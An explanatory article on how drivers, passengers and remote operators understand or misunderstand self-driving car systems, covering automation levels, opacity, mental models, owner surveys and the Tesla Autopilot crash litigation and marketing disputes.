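# How Drivers and Operators Misread Self-Driving Cars, and What That Means for Transparency

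## What a person needs in order to understand a self-driving car's decisions

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating, but it still depends on people. A driver may have to take over, a passenger may have to decide whether to stay aboard, and a remote employee may have to send the car guidance when it gets stuck. They can do these things only if they understand enough of what the software is doing. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, treats this understanding as a matter of attention and belief as well as engineering.

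Suppose a car with its driver assistance on brakes sharply on a dry, empty motorway. The driver can see nothing in the way, and she has a second or two to decide whether to press the accelerator, take the wheel or let the car carry on. It would help her to know whether the sensors have picked up something she has missed. If they haven't, she would want to know whether the software has mistaken a shadow or an overhead sign for an obstacle, whether the braking will continue, and whether she has to deal with it herself. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026), an interview study with 16 American drivers, describes the same predicament, in which the driver has to work out quickly why the car is acting as it is while also deciding whether to intervene.

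### Who watches the road

Whether the job is hers depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind most talk of "levels", defines six, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here, and they are easiest to tell apart by who watches the road.

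At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. If the software misses a stalled van, the driver has to spot it. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, describes the driver's role as "you drive, you monitor" and tells consumers that even the most automated cars they can buy require their undivided attention.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the car watches the road, but only in set conditions such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may look away but must resume control within a limited time when the car issues a takeover request. At Level 4, high automation, the car drives without a human driver within defined places and conditions. *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, an archived NHTSA guide, states that the human need not pay attention under those conditions.

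These levels describe duties, which people don't always fulfill. Under the 2018 edition of SAE International's standard, a driver who stops monitoring a Level 2 car still has the driver's role, even though she is no longer performing it.

The driver is one of four people whose understanding matters. A passenger in a Level 4 car has no driving duty, but still has to judge whether to stay in the car, ask it to stop or call for help. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) points out that passengers can experience safe behaviour as dangerous if it is unusual and the car does not communicate its intention. A test driver works for a company developing a self-driving system and supervises the prototype on public roads. The job is awkward because the company wants a car that needs no driver, while the test driver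 must watch it as if it might fail at any moment. A remote assistant gives a driverless car information or advice from a distance, but the car still does the driving. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, the 2021 revision of the SAE standard added separate terms for remote assistance and remote driving, in which the distant human controls the vehicle. The remote assistant can't feel the car brake or look out of the side window, and has only the information sent over the data link.

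### Where the opacity comes from

These people may be unable to learn some of what they would like to know. Engineering opacity is the part of a system's decision-making that nobody can see or explain from outside, because of secrecy, complexity or learned behaviour. Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in a much-cited 2016 article, and Perry and Ammari find all three in cars.

One obstacle to understanding a self-driving car's decisions is that manufacturers keep their algorithms secret to protect them as commercial property. A company might know that a certain software version brakes too readily under bridges, and the owner would have no way of finding out.

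A person also needs enough technical knowledge to interpret the information they receive. An engineer might be able to explain a car's decision from a log file that recorded a false radar return, but the owner might not understand the file at all, even if the company provided it promptly.

The last is that learned systems are hard to understand. Much driving software relies on deep neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples by adjusting a vast number of numerical weights, whereas older software followed rules that people wrote. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) notes that design engineers typically cannot understand the decisions of a driving controller built this way because they cannot see its inner mechanisms. The manufacturer, like the driver, may therefore not know why a car braked.

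The line between a knowledge gap and inscrutability is blurry. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws on Burrell to distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. An expert may be competent to understand how a network functions and still be unable to because it has too many connections for anyone to go through, and it would be odd to call that expert technically illiterate.

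Different sources of opacity call for different remedies. A law can force a company to disclose what it knows, and plain language can help a lay owner, but neither helps much when a network's own makers can't understand it. For that problem, *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* suggests using inherently transparent learning methods or explanation methods that identify which parts of the input led to a decision. These explanations are useful only if they are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually caused the decision and don't just sound right.

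A driver probably doesn't need to know much about a self-driving car's internal workings. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on a machine when a complete understanding is impractical. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) argue that trust depends on understanding the system, but by this they mean having an accurate mental model that lets the operator understand and predict what the system will do. A driver can have such a model without examining the weights of the car's neural network.

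### What goes on in the driver's head

A mental model is a person's picture of what a system does, why, and where it fails. A driver who knows that her car's cruise control can miss stationary vehicles will be ready to brake as she approaches a queue, but a driver who thinks it reacts to everything won't. Owners can rarely check their mental models against the software, so they rely on folk theories, which are informal explanations they build from experience.

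Unlike a mental model, which is fairly stable, situation awareness concerns the present moment. The standard definition comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. As IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises her 1995 paper, situation awareness consists of perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a driver sees brake lights three cars ahead, understands that the traffic is stopping, and anticipates that she must slow within a few seconds. With automation, she must also keep track of the car itself. *Human Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles* lists vehicle status among the things a driver must know, alongside navigation, surroundings and spatial orientation. She may fail to notice that the steering icon has gone grey (perception), to understand that this means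 lane-keeping is off (comprehension), or to anticipate that the car will run wide at the next bend (projection).

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the present conditions. People tend to misuse a system they trust too much, and to leave a useful one switched off when they trust it too little. Lee and See want trust to be specific to the function and the moment, rather than a single overall level of trust in the car. A driver may be right to trust the speed control on a dry motorway but wrong to trust the lane-keeping in roadworks ten minutes later.

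They also sort the information that supports trust into three kinds: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works), and purpose (why its designers built it). For the driver on the motorway, these would be how often the car has braked with nothing in its way, how it detects obstacles, and what kind of road its designers built it for.

Overreliance means depending on automation beyond its abilities, usually by no longer monitoring it. In Lee and See's example, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A driver who answers messages while a Level 2 system follows the lane is doing much the same thing. Lee and See distinguish overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude, because workload and other pressures also affect what people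 do. For example, a tired driver may stop watching a system she doesn't particularly trust.

Mode confusion is a wrong belief about which functions are on and who is responsible for what. For example, a driver might nudge the wheel to avoid a pothole, which in her car switches off the steering assistance but leaves the cruise control running. Because the car holds its speed and feels much the same, she may not notice the change until the road curves. Liu (2024), in *Transparency Assessment of Automated Vehicle Human-Machine Interface*, a Munich dissertation on dashboard displays, cites a study in which Level 2 drivers were sometimes unaware that the automation had disengaged. For *Autonomous driving systems* (2017), Endsley recorded six months of her own driving in a Tesla Model S and reported mode confusion, trouble forming a mental model and a susceptibility to distraction. Her report covers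 only one driver in one car, though few drivers are likely to be better prepared than she was.

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Level 2 requires sustained monitoring, which people are bad at. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?* observes that partial automation relies on humans for this task, even though research on human-computer interaction has consistently found problems with attention, fatigue and slower responses.

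Good intentions don't keep a driver attentive when the car rarely needs correcting. Suppose a system needs correcting once every 2,000 kilometres, and a driver commutes 40 kilometres a day. She will go about fifty working days between corrections. On all the other days, watching makes no difference, so with each uneventful trip she learns to treat it as unnecessary. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025), a review of research on cars that explain their decisions, reports that monotonous automated driving causes fatigue and that high trust may reduce attention. It also cites an experiment in which drivers adjusted their trust quickly once the car clearly demonstrated its limitations. A car that rarely fails gives drivers few chances to make that adjustment. When it does fail, the driver has to go from having almost nothing to do to diagnosing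 a fault and steering at the same time.

Laboratory work on automation in general shows how many failures people can miss. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that Lee and See describe, people monitored automation of constant reliability. Those who had scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, missing nearly half, and those who had scored low detected 18.7%. It is surprising that the more complacent group did better, and Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

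Improving a Level 2 system doesn't automatically make it safer. The number of uncaught failures is the total number of failures multiplied by the share the driver misses. If an update halves the failures but the driver goes from missing one in ten to missing three in ten, uncaught failures rise by half. Whether real drivers become that much less attentive is an empirical question, but that possibility is one reason manufacturers fit driver monitoring systems, which use sensors and software to judge whether the driver is paying attention to the road.

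### Five conditions

All this can be turned into a checklist. Take one fact about the braking car, that its software has mistaken an overhead sign for an obstacle. For that fact to help the driver, it must meet five conditions:

1. It must be available. If nobody can establish what triggered the braking, there is nothing to pass on.
2. It must be shown. The software may log a phantom obstacle while the dashboard stays blank.
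3. She must notice it. An icon behind the steering wheel does little for a driver who is looking in her mirror.
4. She must understand it correctly. An amber triangle could mean an obstacle ahead or a faulty sensor.
5. She must understand it in time to act, which here means before the lorry behind has closed the gap.

The list is a working tool, not an established scale, but parts of it resemble earlier work. Noticing and understanding correspond to Endsley's perception and comprehension. The time limit resembles part of Liu's method of scoring a display, which combines how much users understand with how long they need before they feel they understand it. Liu devised the method because many researchers had equated transparency with the amount of information on display. Adding information can make a display worse. In one experiment that Liu reviews, extra layers of information about an automated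 car's navigation raised people's trust and acceptance but lowered their situation awareness.

Availability and display fail mostly because of engineering opacity, while noticing, understanding and timing fail mostly because of human factors. The two groups are connected because people fill gaps in their knowledge with guesses. Lee and See describe how people infer a machine's inner process from its performance, and its designers' intent from the process. A driver who gets no reason for the braking may decide that the car "doesn't like bridges". If the car then brakes for a stopped van under another bridge, she may press the accelerator. An investigator might put that down to driver error, and she did misunderstand the car, but the dashboard hadn't shown her why it braked.

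### Information for now and information for later

After a crash, the investigator needs much more information than the driver did. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues treat the need for explanation as dependent on who is asking, the driving task and timing. The driver has only seconds and can use one or two facts; anything more gets in her way. The investigator has months and wants as much as possible, including the sensor data, the sequence of objects the software registered, correctly or not, the software version, and every alert and when it sounded.

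Much of the legal interest in transparency concerns its use after a crash. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) calls opacity one of the most critical issues for victims trying to prove what caused their injury, and predicts that traceability requirements will ease that burden. It also warns that attempts to explain a black-box model may not be enough to demonstrate causality. These are good reasons to make cars keep records. But keeping records is separate from informing the driver, and a car can do either without the other. For example, it could fully record a phantom obstacle while showing the driver nothing. If the manufacturer releases the complete logs a year after a crash, they can help the court, but they come too late for a driver who had two seconds to react.

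## How owners explain their cars' behaviour

Perry and Ammari collected owners' folk theories by interviewing 16 people for 45 to 90 minutes each. They recruited them through social media, a website for research volunteers and flyers at charging stations. All 16 had driven their cars for at least six months. Twelve drove Teslas, ten of them with a beta (test) version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driver assistance. Of the other four, two drove Polestars, one a Chevrolet and one a Mitsubishi.

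### Theories about what the car can see

Many of the owners' theories were about what their cars sensed. A Tesla owner in New Jersey thought his car stopped in busy streets because it was sensing too many vehicles and pedestrians at once. A Polestar owner from the same state found that his car's assistance had trouble on long, empty roads in North Dakota and Montana, and concluded that it needed a steady supply of input to keep going. Both could be right, since they drove different makes, but neither could check.

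Other owners had ideas about which objects the software recognises. One in Tennessee had seen his Tesla swerve around a deer but drive straight through boxes and potholes. Perry and Ammari describe this as a theory about size, although he said the boxes were large. A Maryland owner thought his Tesla wouldn't avoid anything that didn't look like a cone. The swerve around the deer counts against that theory if the two cars ran similar software, but the Maryland owner could judge only from his own incidents.

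Owners acted on these theories. One in Georgia kept the system off along crowded seaside boardwalks. A Californian driving through roadworks grabbed the wheel when he saw the painted lane line run under a concrete barrier, and he now treats lines like that as a sign to take control. A Mitsubishi owner in Texas thought his car steered by the lane markings and that this was why the system switched itself off in bad weather.

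### Theories about how the car decides

Owners also described the car as thinking. A Tesla owner in New Jersey said that at complicated junctions his car would try to figure out which way to go and sometimes seem to commit to the wrong road. He usually took over there. But he blamed the car's hesitation at left turns across oncoming traffic on overly cautious software, and he wished Tesla would make it less cautious.

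The second theory, that the car is merely timid, is riskier because it may tempt drivers to hurry the car along. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 users of Full Self-Driving, two of whom pressed the accelerator when the car hesitated at intersections or stop signs. This does no harm if the software was only being cautious, but if it had detected an approaching car that the driver had missed, she would be overriding the warning.

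Tesla's driving profiles, which range from "Chill" to "Mad Max", encouraged owners to think of the car as having a personality. One owner in North Carolina started extremely cautious and made the settings more aggressive as he got used to the system. A Californian found Chill so conservative that her car stopped completely at speed bumps, which the driver behind might not expect. Perry and Ammari point out that owners had to learn by trial and error what each profile meant in practice.

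### Why phantom braking is so hard to explain

Most folk theories link the car's behaviour to something the driver can see, such as a confusing junction or a missing line. Phantom braking is sudden braking with no visible cause, so almost any hidden cause fits. A Tesla owner in Washington State wondered whether the front camera had produced an optical illusion of a hole in the road, then admitted that his household hadn't worked out "the latest bout". The Californian with the speed bumps suspected overpass shadows, because her car had braked suddenly at 75 miles per hour with traffic behind her.

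She could hardly test that theory. She would have to drive under the same overpass in the same light with the same software, and preferably with no one behind her, for safety. Even if the car didn't brake, the theory might still be right, because the fault might only occur occasionally. Manufacturers can't simply adjust the software to prevent unneeded braking either, because a car that ignores more doubtful obstacles may also ignore some real ones.

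Drivers who look for an official explanation don't always find one. One driver quoted in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users, was on an interstate in perfect weather when the car slowed almost instantly from 80 miles per hour to about 40. The driver checked the car's reporting, found nothing about the incident, and didn't use the system for the next month or so. Other drivers in the study blamed Tesla's switch from radar to cameras. They may have been right, but that wouldn't help them predict where the car would brake next.

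Some owners manage a risk without explaining what causes it. The North Carolina owner trusts the system less in snow because phantom braking on a slick road could make the car lose its grip, and that precaution makes sense whatever causes the braking.

### How updates make a theory obsolete

Owners build their folk theories over months, but the manufacturer can change the software overnight. One owner, a software engineer, told Mukherjee and colleagues about having to rebuild trust in the car after each update and relearn what it could and couldn't do. Another said phantom braking had become less frequent in recent versions. The researchers stopped at 17 interviews partly because they worried that new software would mean participants were describing different systems.

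Suppose an owner has driven through a junction 100 times without trouble. A system that fails there 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing that perfect record, so the owner can be fairly confident that the failure rate isn't much higher than 3%. If an update changes how the car handles junctions, the record is weak evidence of how the new version will perform. The owner may not know that this part of the software has changed.

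Some updates make an owner's theory of the car too cautious. If Tesla fixes a fault that occurred on a gravel road, an owner who still takes over there loses only a little convenience. It is worse when an update introduces a fault on a road the owner trusts. One of Mukherjee and colleagues' participants used the system on "a section of the road that I know it's good at". That rule is sensible only while the car keeps behaving the same way.

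There is little direct evidence on updates, however. Perry and Ammari suggest that phantom braking may come in waves that follow updates, but they infer this from the Washington owner's phrase about the latest bout. Neither they nor Mukherjee and colleagues tested what owners knew before and after an update. Cars can also surprise their owners for other reasons. Another participant in the Mukherjee study said his car took familiar intersections the same way 98 times in a hundred, then did something different "out of the blue".

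### Switching the system off by accident

Drivers sometimes take control without meaning to. The Washington owner rested his elbow on the armrest to keep steady pressure on the wheel, which the car required as proof that he was there. If he flinched and gripped the wheel, he took over the steering without wanting to. He also tapped the brake by reflex as he entered corners, which shut the system off. The North Carolina owner found that barely touching the brake pedal was enough to shut it off.

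A survey from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, suggests that many owners might not know when their own steering switches off lane centering. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan vehicles with Level 2 systems. Each owner watched a video of a driver steering from one side of the lane to the other, and was asked how their own car would respond. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's lane centering stayed on during this manoeuvre, while Tesla's and GM's switched off. Most owners of each make thought theirs stayed on.

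A Tesla owner who edged away from a lorry might therefore have believed the car was still steering when it wasn't. The researchers found no evidence that experience corrected this belief. Their sample was probably better informed than the average owner, because they had excluded 1,491 people who couldn't find basic information about the system on a picture of the dashboard. After its own road tests, the American motoring organisation AAA recommended in its *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) that manufacturers make it more obvious when a feature has switched off.

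### Asking the manufacturer

An owner who suspects a fault can try to report it. Of Perry and Ammari's 16 owners, only the North Carolina owner described using a button that records a short snapshot of the drive and sends it to the engineers. He pressed it repeatedly on the gravel road leading to his home, where the car kept jerking. He got no reply and no indication of what data he had shared. After an eventual update, the car handled the road better, but he could only guess that his reports had helped.

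The cars' logs might have settled some of these questions, but the owners had little access to them. Only the Californian shared her Tesla logs with the researchers. She could get them because state privacy law entitled her to request her data, and she hadn't looked at them until the researchers asked. The other Tesla owners couldn't get theirs.

Perry and Ammari argue that this leaves drivers isolated, and report that none of their participants knew whether other people had similar problems. This seems overstated. The Californian told them that she had read about Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system, disengaging just before crashes "for a lot of people". Several of Mukherjee and colleagues' participants had heard about phantom braking from other owners before it happened to them, and many belonged to online groups about Full Self-Driving. Owners can compare stories, but they lack the manufacturer's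 data, which could show whether 500 cars had braked under the same bridge. Perry and Ammari propose sharing such patterns with drivers, along with the sensor inputs behind an unexpected manoeuvre.

### What larger studies add

The 16 interviews reveal some of the theories owners hold, but not how common each theory is. Even if four of 16 randomly chosen owners mentioned a theory, 7% to 52% of all owners could plausibly hold it. This sample was far from random, as all 16 owners had volunteered, 13 were men, and three-quarters drove Teslas. The interviews also relied on memory. Perry and Ammari didn't check the theories against engineering records, so their study can't establish which were accurate.

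Larger surveys find gaps in more basic knowledge. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners whose cars, according to an equipment catalogue, all had adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard. Adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Some 17.1% of the owners wrongly believed that their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% that it lacked lane keeping assistance. Because every car had both features, the survey couldn't detect the more dangerous mistake of relying on a feature that isn't there.

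People also misjudge how much they know. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) surveyed a non-representative sample of 3,466 drivers for *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Buyers of new cars rated their understanding of adaptive cruise control more highly than buyers of used cars did, but their measured understanding was no higher. Both groups had moderate but incomplete knowledge. Most buyers who had tried to learn about the feature did so by driving with it or reading the manual.

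How well does driving with it work? Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed 37 people for six months after they bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. They tested the owners six times on what the system does and where it fails, for example whether it reliably detects motorcycles. Most of the questions were true or false, so guessing would get about half of those right. The average scores on the system's limits, and the owners' confidence in their answers to the whole test, changed as follows:

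| Week | Correct answers about limits | Confidence (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 65.9% | 84.1% |

Knowledge of the limits improved in the first month or two and then levelled off, while confidence kept rising. The overall gain in confidence was statistically significant, but the gain in knowledge was only marginally so. An earlier experiment that Carney and colleagues cite may explain why knowledge levelled off. Its 15 drivers learned quickly at first but seemed less aware of limits they hadn't encountered themselves.

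After six months of driving, 12 of the 37 owners combined weak knowledge with high confidence. They answered 67% of all the questions correctly, slightly fewer than at the start, though their confidence had risen by 18.5 percentage points. The decline may partly reflect the researchers' decision to group owners by their final scores, which makes a drop in the weak groups more likely to appear.

### When a wrong theory is still safe

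A driver who is wrong about why her car fails can still be safe if she takes over wherever it fails. The Georgia owner may be mistaken about how his car works in a crowd, but he drives the boardwalk himself, so the mistake only makes the car less convenient. Similarly, someone who believes the cone theory and expects the car to hit everything except cones will watch for obstacles constantly.

Whether owners overestimate or underestimate their system matters more than how far off they are. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, 59% of GM owners thought their system wasn't designed for extended hands-free driving, although it allowed this on certain roads. That mistake was harmless, but 45% of Tesla owners thought their system let them take their hands off the wheel for 30 seconds or longer, when it required them to keep their hands on.

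Theories that credit the car with superior senses are the most worrying. One of Mukherjee and colleagues' participants drove through a storm in which he could barely see out of the windscreen, and concluded that "the car saw everything". He knew only that it had got through. If he relies on the car in the next storm, he will be least able to spot a mistake, and two of Perry and Ammari's Tesla owners had found that the system performed badly in fog or heavy rain.

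The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance* (2020) describes a simulator experiment that tested how 78 drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control affected their driving. Drivers with strong mental models scored 93% on a test of how the system works, and those with weak models scored 66%. When the system responded to a slow vehicle ahead, the weak group was less likely to switch it off, but this did little harm because the car was already slowing down. In three other situations, including a slow motorcycle and roadworks, the system didn't respond. Among the drivers who switched it off in these situations, those with weak models did so later and came much closer to the obstacle. Collisions were rare, but the weak group had more of them.

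Experience made up only some of the difference. Carney and colleagues tested 27 of their owners on the same events after six months. The owners reacted about as fast as the strong group when the vehicle ahead drifted towards the shoulder, but more slowly when they came up behind the motorcycle. The strong group had received a modest amount of information about the system's limits before driving. They had also started with more experience of adaptive cruise control, so the difference can't be attributed to the instruction alone. But the instruction covered failures that an owner might not meet in six months on the road.

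## What Tesla drivers were led to believe about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Before their first trip, owners know the name of their car's driving system and have probably seen an advertisement or a video of it at work. After that, they go by what the screen shows and how smoothly the car drives. People have argued for years about Tesla's names and advertising, and a lawsuit over one fatal crash has produced an unusually detailed public record of what a driver thought his car would do.

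### What a name suggests

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a survey of what drivers infer from the names of driver-assistance systems. Interviewers asked 2,005 American drivers about five Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Driving Assistant Plus, ProPilot Assist, Super Cruise and Traffic Jam Assist. Each person heard two of the names, chosen at random, and was told nothing about who made the systems or what they did. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Only Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving at the time. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others.

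With roughly 800 answers per name, a gap of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the survey measured the first impressions of drivers in general, most of whom had never used the system. Some may also have recognised the name Autopilot and answered from what they had heard about Tesla.

A 2020 experiment by the AAA Foundation came closer to how people learn about these systems in a showroom. The foundation briefed 90 people on the same Level 2 system under two invented names. One group learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed what the system could do, and the other learned about "DriveAssist" from material that stressed its limits and the driver's duties. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% in the DriveAssist group. The experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that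 of the briefing because both changed together, so it is better evidence about sales pitches than about names.

In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida cites the figure in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling in the lawsuit over the fatal crash. Seven percent of drivers is a lot of people if a company sells millions of cars. According to the same ruling, NHTSA considered the name misleading because it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control", and noted that other manufacturers generally preferred words like "assist".

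Both American studies predate the current name of Tesla's more advanced system. Tesla originally called it Full Self-Driving (FSD), then added "Supervised" in brackets after experts and regulators complained that the name was misleading. The added word corrects the most dangerous reading of the name, but only for people who hear it, and Digital Trends (2026) points out that headlines and social media tend to use the short version. It also reports that Tesla offered to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany's transport ministry objected to the name, while the American name stayed the same.

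### What George McGee expected

On 25 April 2019, George McGee crashed his Tesla Model S on an unlit country road near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He had owned the car for about three months and was driving with Autopilot on. Its cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road, so he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt. Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla.

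McGee testified that he knew the car wasn't self-driving. He accepted that it would not detect stop signs or traffic lights, and he correctly understood that he was responsible for driving safely.

McGee was much less accurate about what the car could do. He thought Autopilot would keep him in his lane, avoid crashes, and stop for a parked car in the way. He called the system a "copilot". Judge Beth Bloom wrote that a reasonable juror might take this to mean that McGee saw himself as a captain who was ultimately responsible for the voyage, but whose copilot was largely capable of stepping in. A driver who believes this can sincerely agree with every reminder that he is in charge and still look down for his phone, because he thinks the car is monitoring the road for a moment.

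It is harder to establish where he got the idea. McGee said his beliefs came from information about the car and probably from online videos, including one that showed Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. The plaintiffs pointed to a commercial in which Tesla claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and to several statements by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, including a prediction two days before the crash that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard the statements, and he didn't think anything Musk said had affected his decision to buy the car.

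McGee may have learned more from the car's own behaviour. He had bought the system to help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. In three months he collected 23 "strikeouts", about one every four days, in which the car disabled Autopilot because he wasn't paying attention. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and carry on with Autopilot. If none of those lapses led to a crash, each would have given him a little more reason to think the car could manage without him.

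McGee may also have made a narrower mistake. When a driver presses the accelerator, Tesla's cruise control stops braking but the car keeps steering. The car displayed a message about this 66 seconds before the crash. If McGee missed it, he could have felt the car following the lane and assumed it would also slow down when needed. That would be mode confusion in the strict sense, though his testimony about Autopilot in general doesn't show what he believed in that minute. The two sides also disputed whether pressing the pedal had disabled the separate emergency braking system.

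### How the jury divided the blame

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had sold a defective system and failed to warn people about it. They said Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, monitored them more effectively, and made the car warn or brake for the obstacle it had detected. Their human factors expert, Mary Cummings, thought McGee had become complacent and was confused about Autopilot's abilities. She conceded that she had no scientific study or data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users.

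In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road, and Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances. The pre-trial record gave Tesla some support. One of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without using it.

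In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it.

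The verdict is not a finding that the word Autopilot caused the crash. The jury heard four theories of liability: no restrictions on where drivers could use Autopilot, weak driver monitoring, failure to warn of or brake for the obstacle, and inadequate warnings about the product. Tesla complains in its motion that nobody can tell which of them the jury accepted. Stempel (2025) reported that Judge Bloom had also dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial.

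The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September 2026 the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla urged the court to throw out the verdict, again citing the driver's recklessness, in a filing covered on 9 November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Several business groups back Tesla, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*).

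### California's case against the names

An injured person who sues has to show that a defect or a missing warning contributed to a particular crash, but a regulator can challenge the advertising itself. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving and with its claims about the systems.

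In December 2025 an administrative law judge agreed that the marketing was deceptive and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The department held off and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name of Full Self-Driving, and it then stopped using the word Autopilot to market its cars in the state. Claims Journal reported that the department accepted these changes in February 2026, and Tesla avoided a halt to its California sales.

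The threat of the penalty worked, and future buyers will see a more cautious description. The new description does less for people who already own the cars. Someone who bought a Tesla in 2019 learned the word Autopilot from the company, then had years of driving to form their own idea of what it meant.

### Are Tesla's warnings enough?

Tesla says that its warnings are explicit, which they are, and that drivers are responsible for heeding them. In the owner's manual, Tesla describes its cruise control as "not a collision warning or avoidance system" and tells drivers never to depend on it to slow the car adequately. Tesla restricts Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, to highways and limited-access roads. Before McGee first used Autosteer, he had to accept its limits on the touchscreen, and the car displayed a reminder each time he switched Autosteer on.

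According to Tesla, the problem was that McGee never read the manual. The plaintiffs complained that it was available only on the car's touchscreen, and Judge Bloom let the failure-to-warn claim go to trial partly because the risks might be hard to find there. Tesla reasonably replied that McGee hadn't read the paper manuals for his previous cars either.

McGee testified that he would probably still have expected the car to stop even after reading the manual's warnings. This helps Tesla on causation, since it suggests that a better manual wouldn't have changed his behaviour. But it also suggests that text may not correct drivers' mental models. The survey by Mueller and colleagues supports this concern, since many Tesla owners were wrong about the hands-on rule although the car regularly reminded them of it.

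The warnings on the night of the crash are harder to assess. Tesla counts one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, relying on the pre-trial filings, recorded only one alert in the last 66 seconds. It was a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off without explanation. Both accounts can be right if the other alerts came at the start of Tesla's 75 seconds. In that case, McGee drove about a mile without a warning before the last one, which came when he was about 50 yards from the Tahoe and looking at the floor.

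Tesla also undercut its written instructions by letting drivers ignore them. The manual ruled out using Autosteer on roads like the one in Key Largo, but the car allowed it there. An owner who can switch on a feature every day on the same country road has some reason to think it is suitable there. NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot invited more confidence than was justified because it took over much of the driving but had weak controls on how people used it.

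That conclusion led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but it sent out a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Cummings thought the update would "probably" have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended from using Autosteer that day. If she is right, it would have done so without correcting his beliefs. But the update didn't confine Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. After noting 20 crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was adequate.

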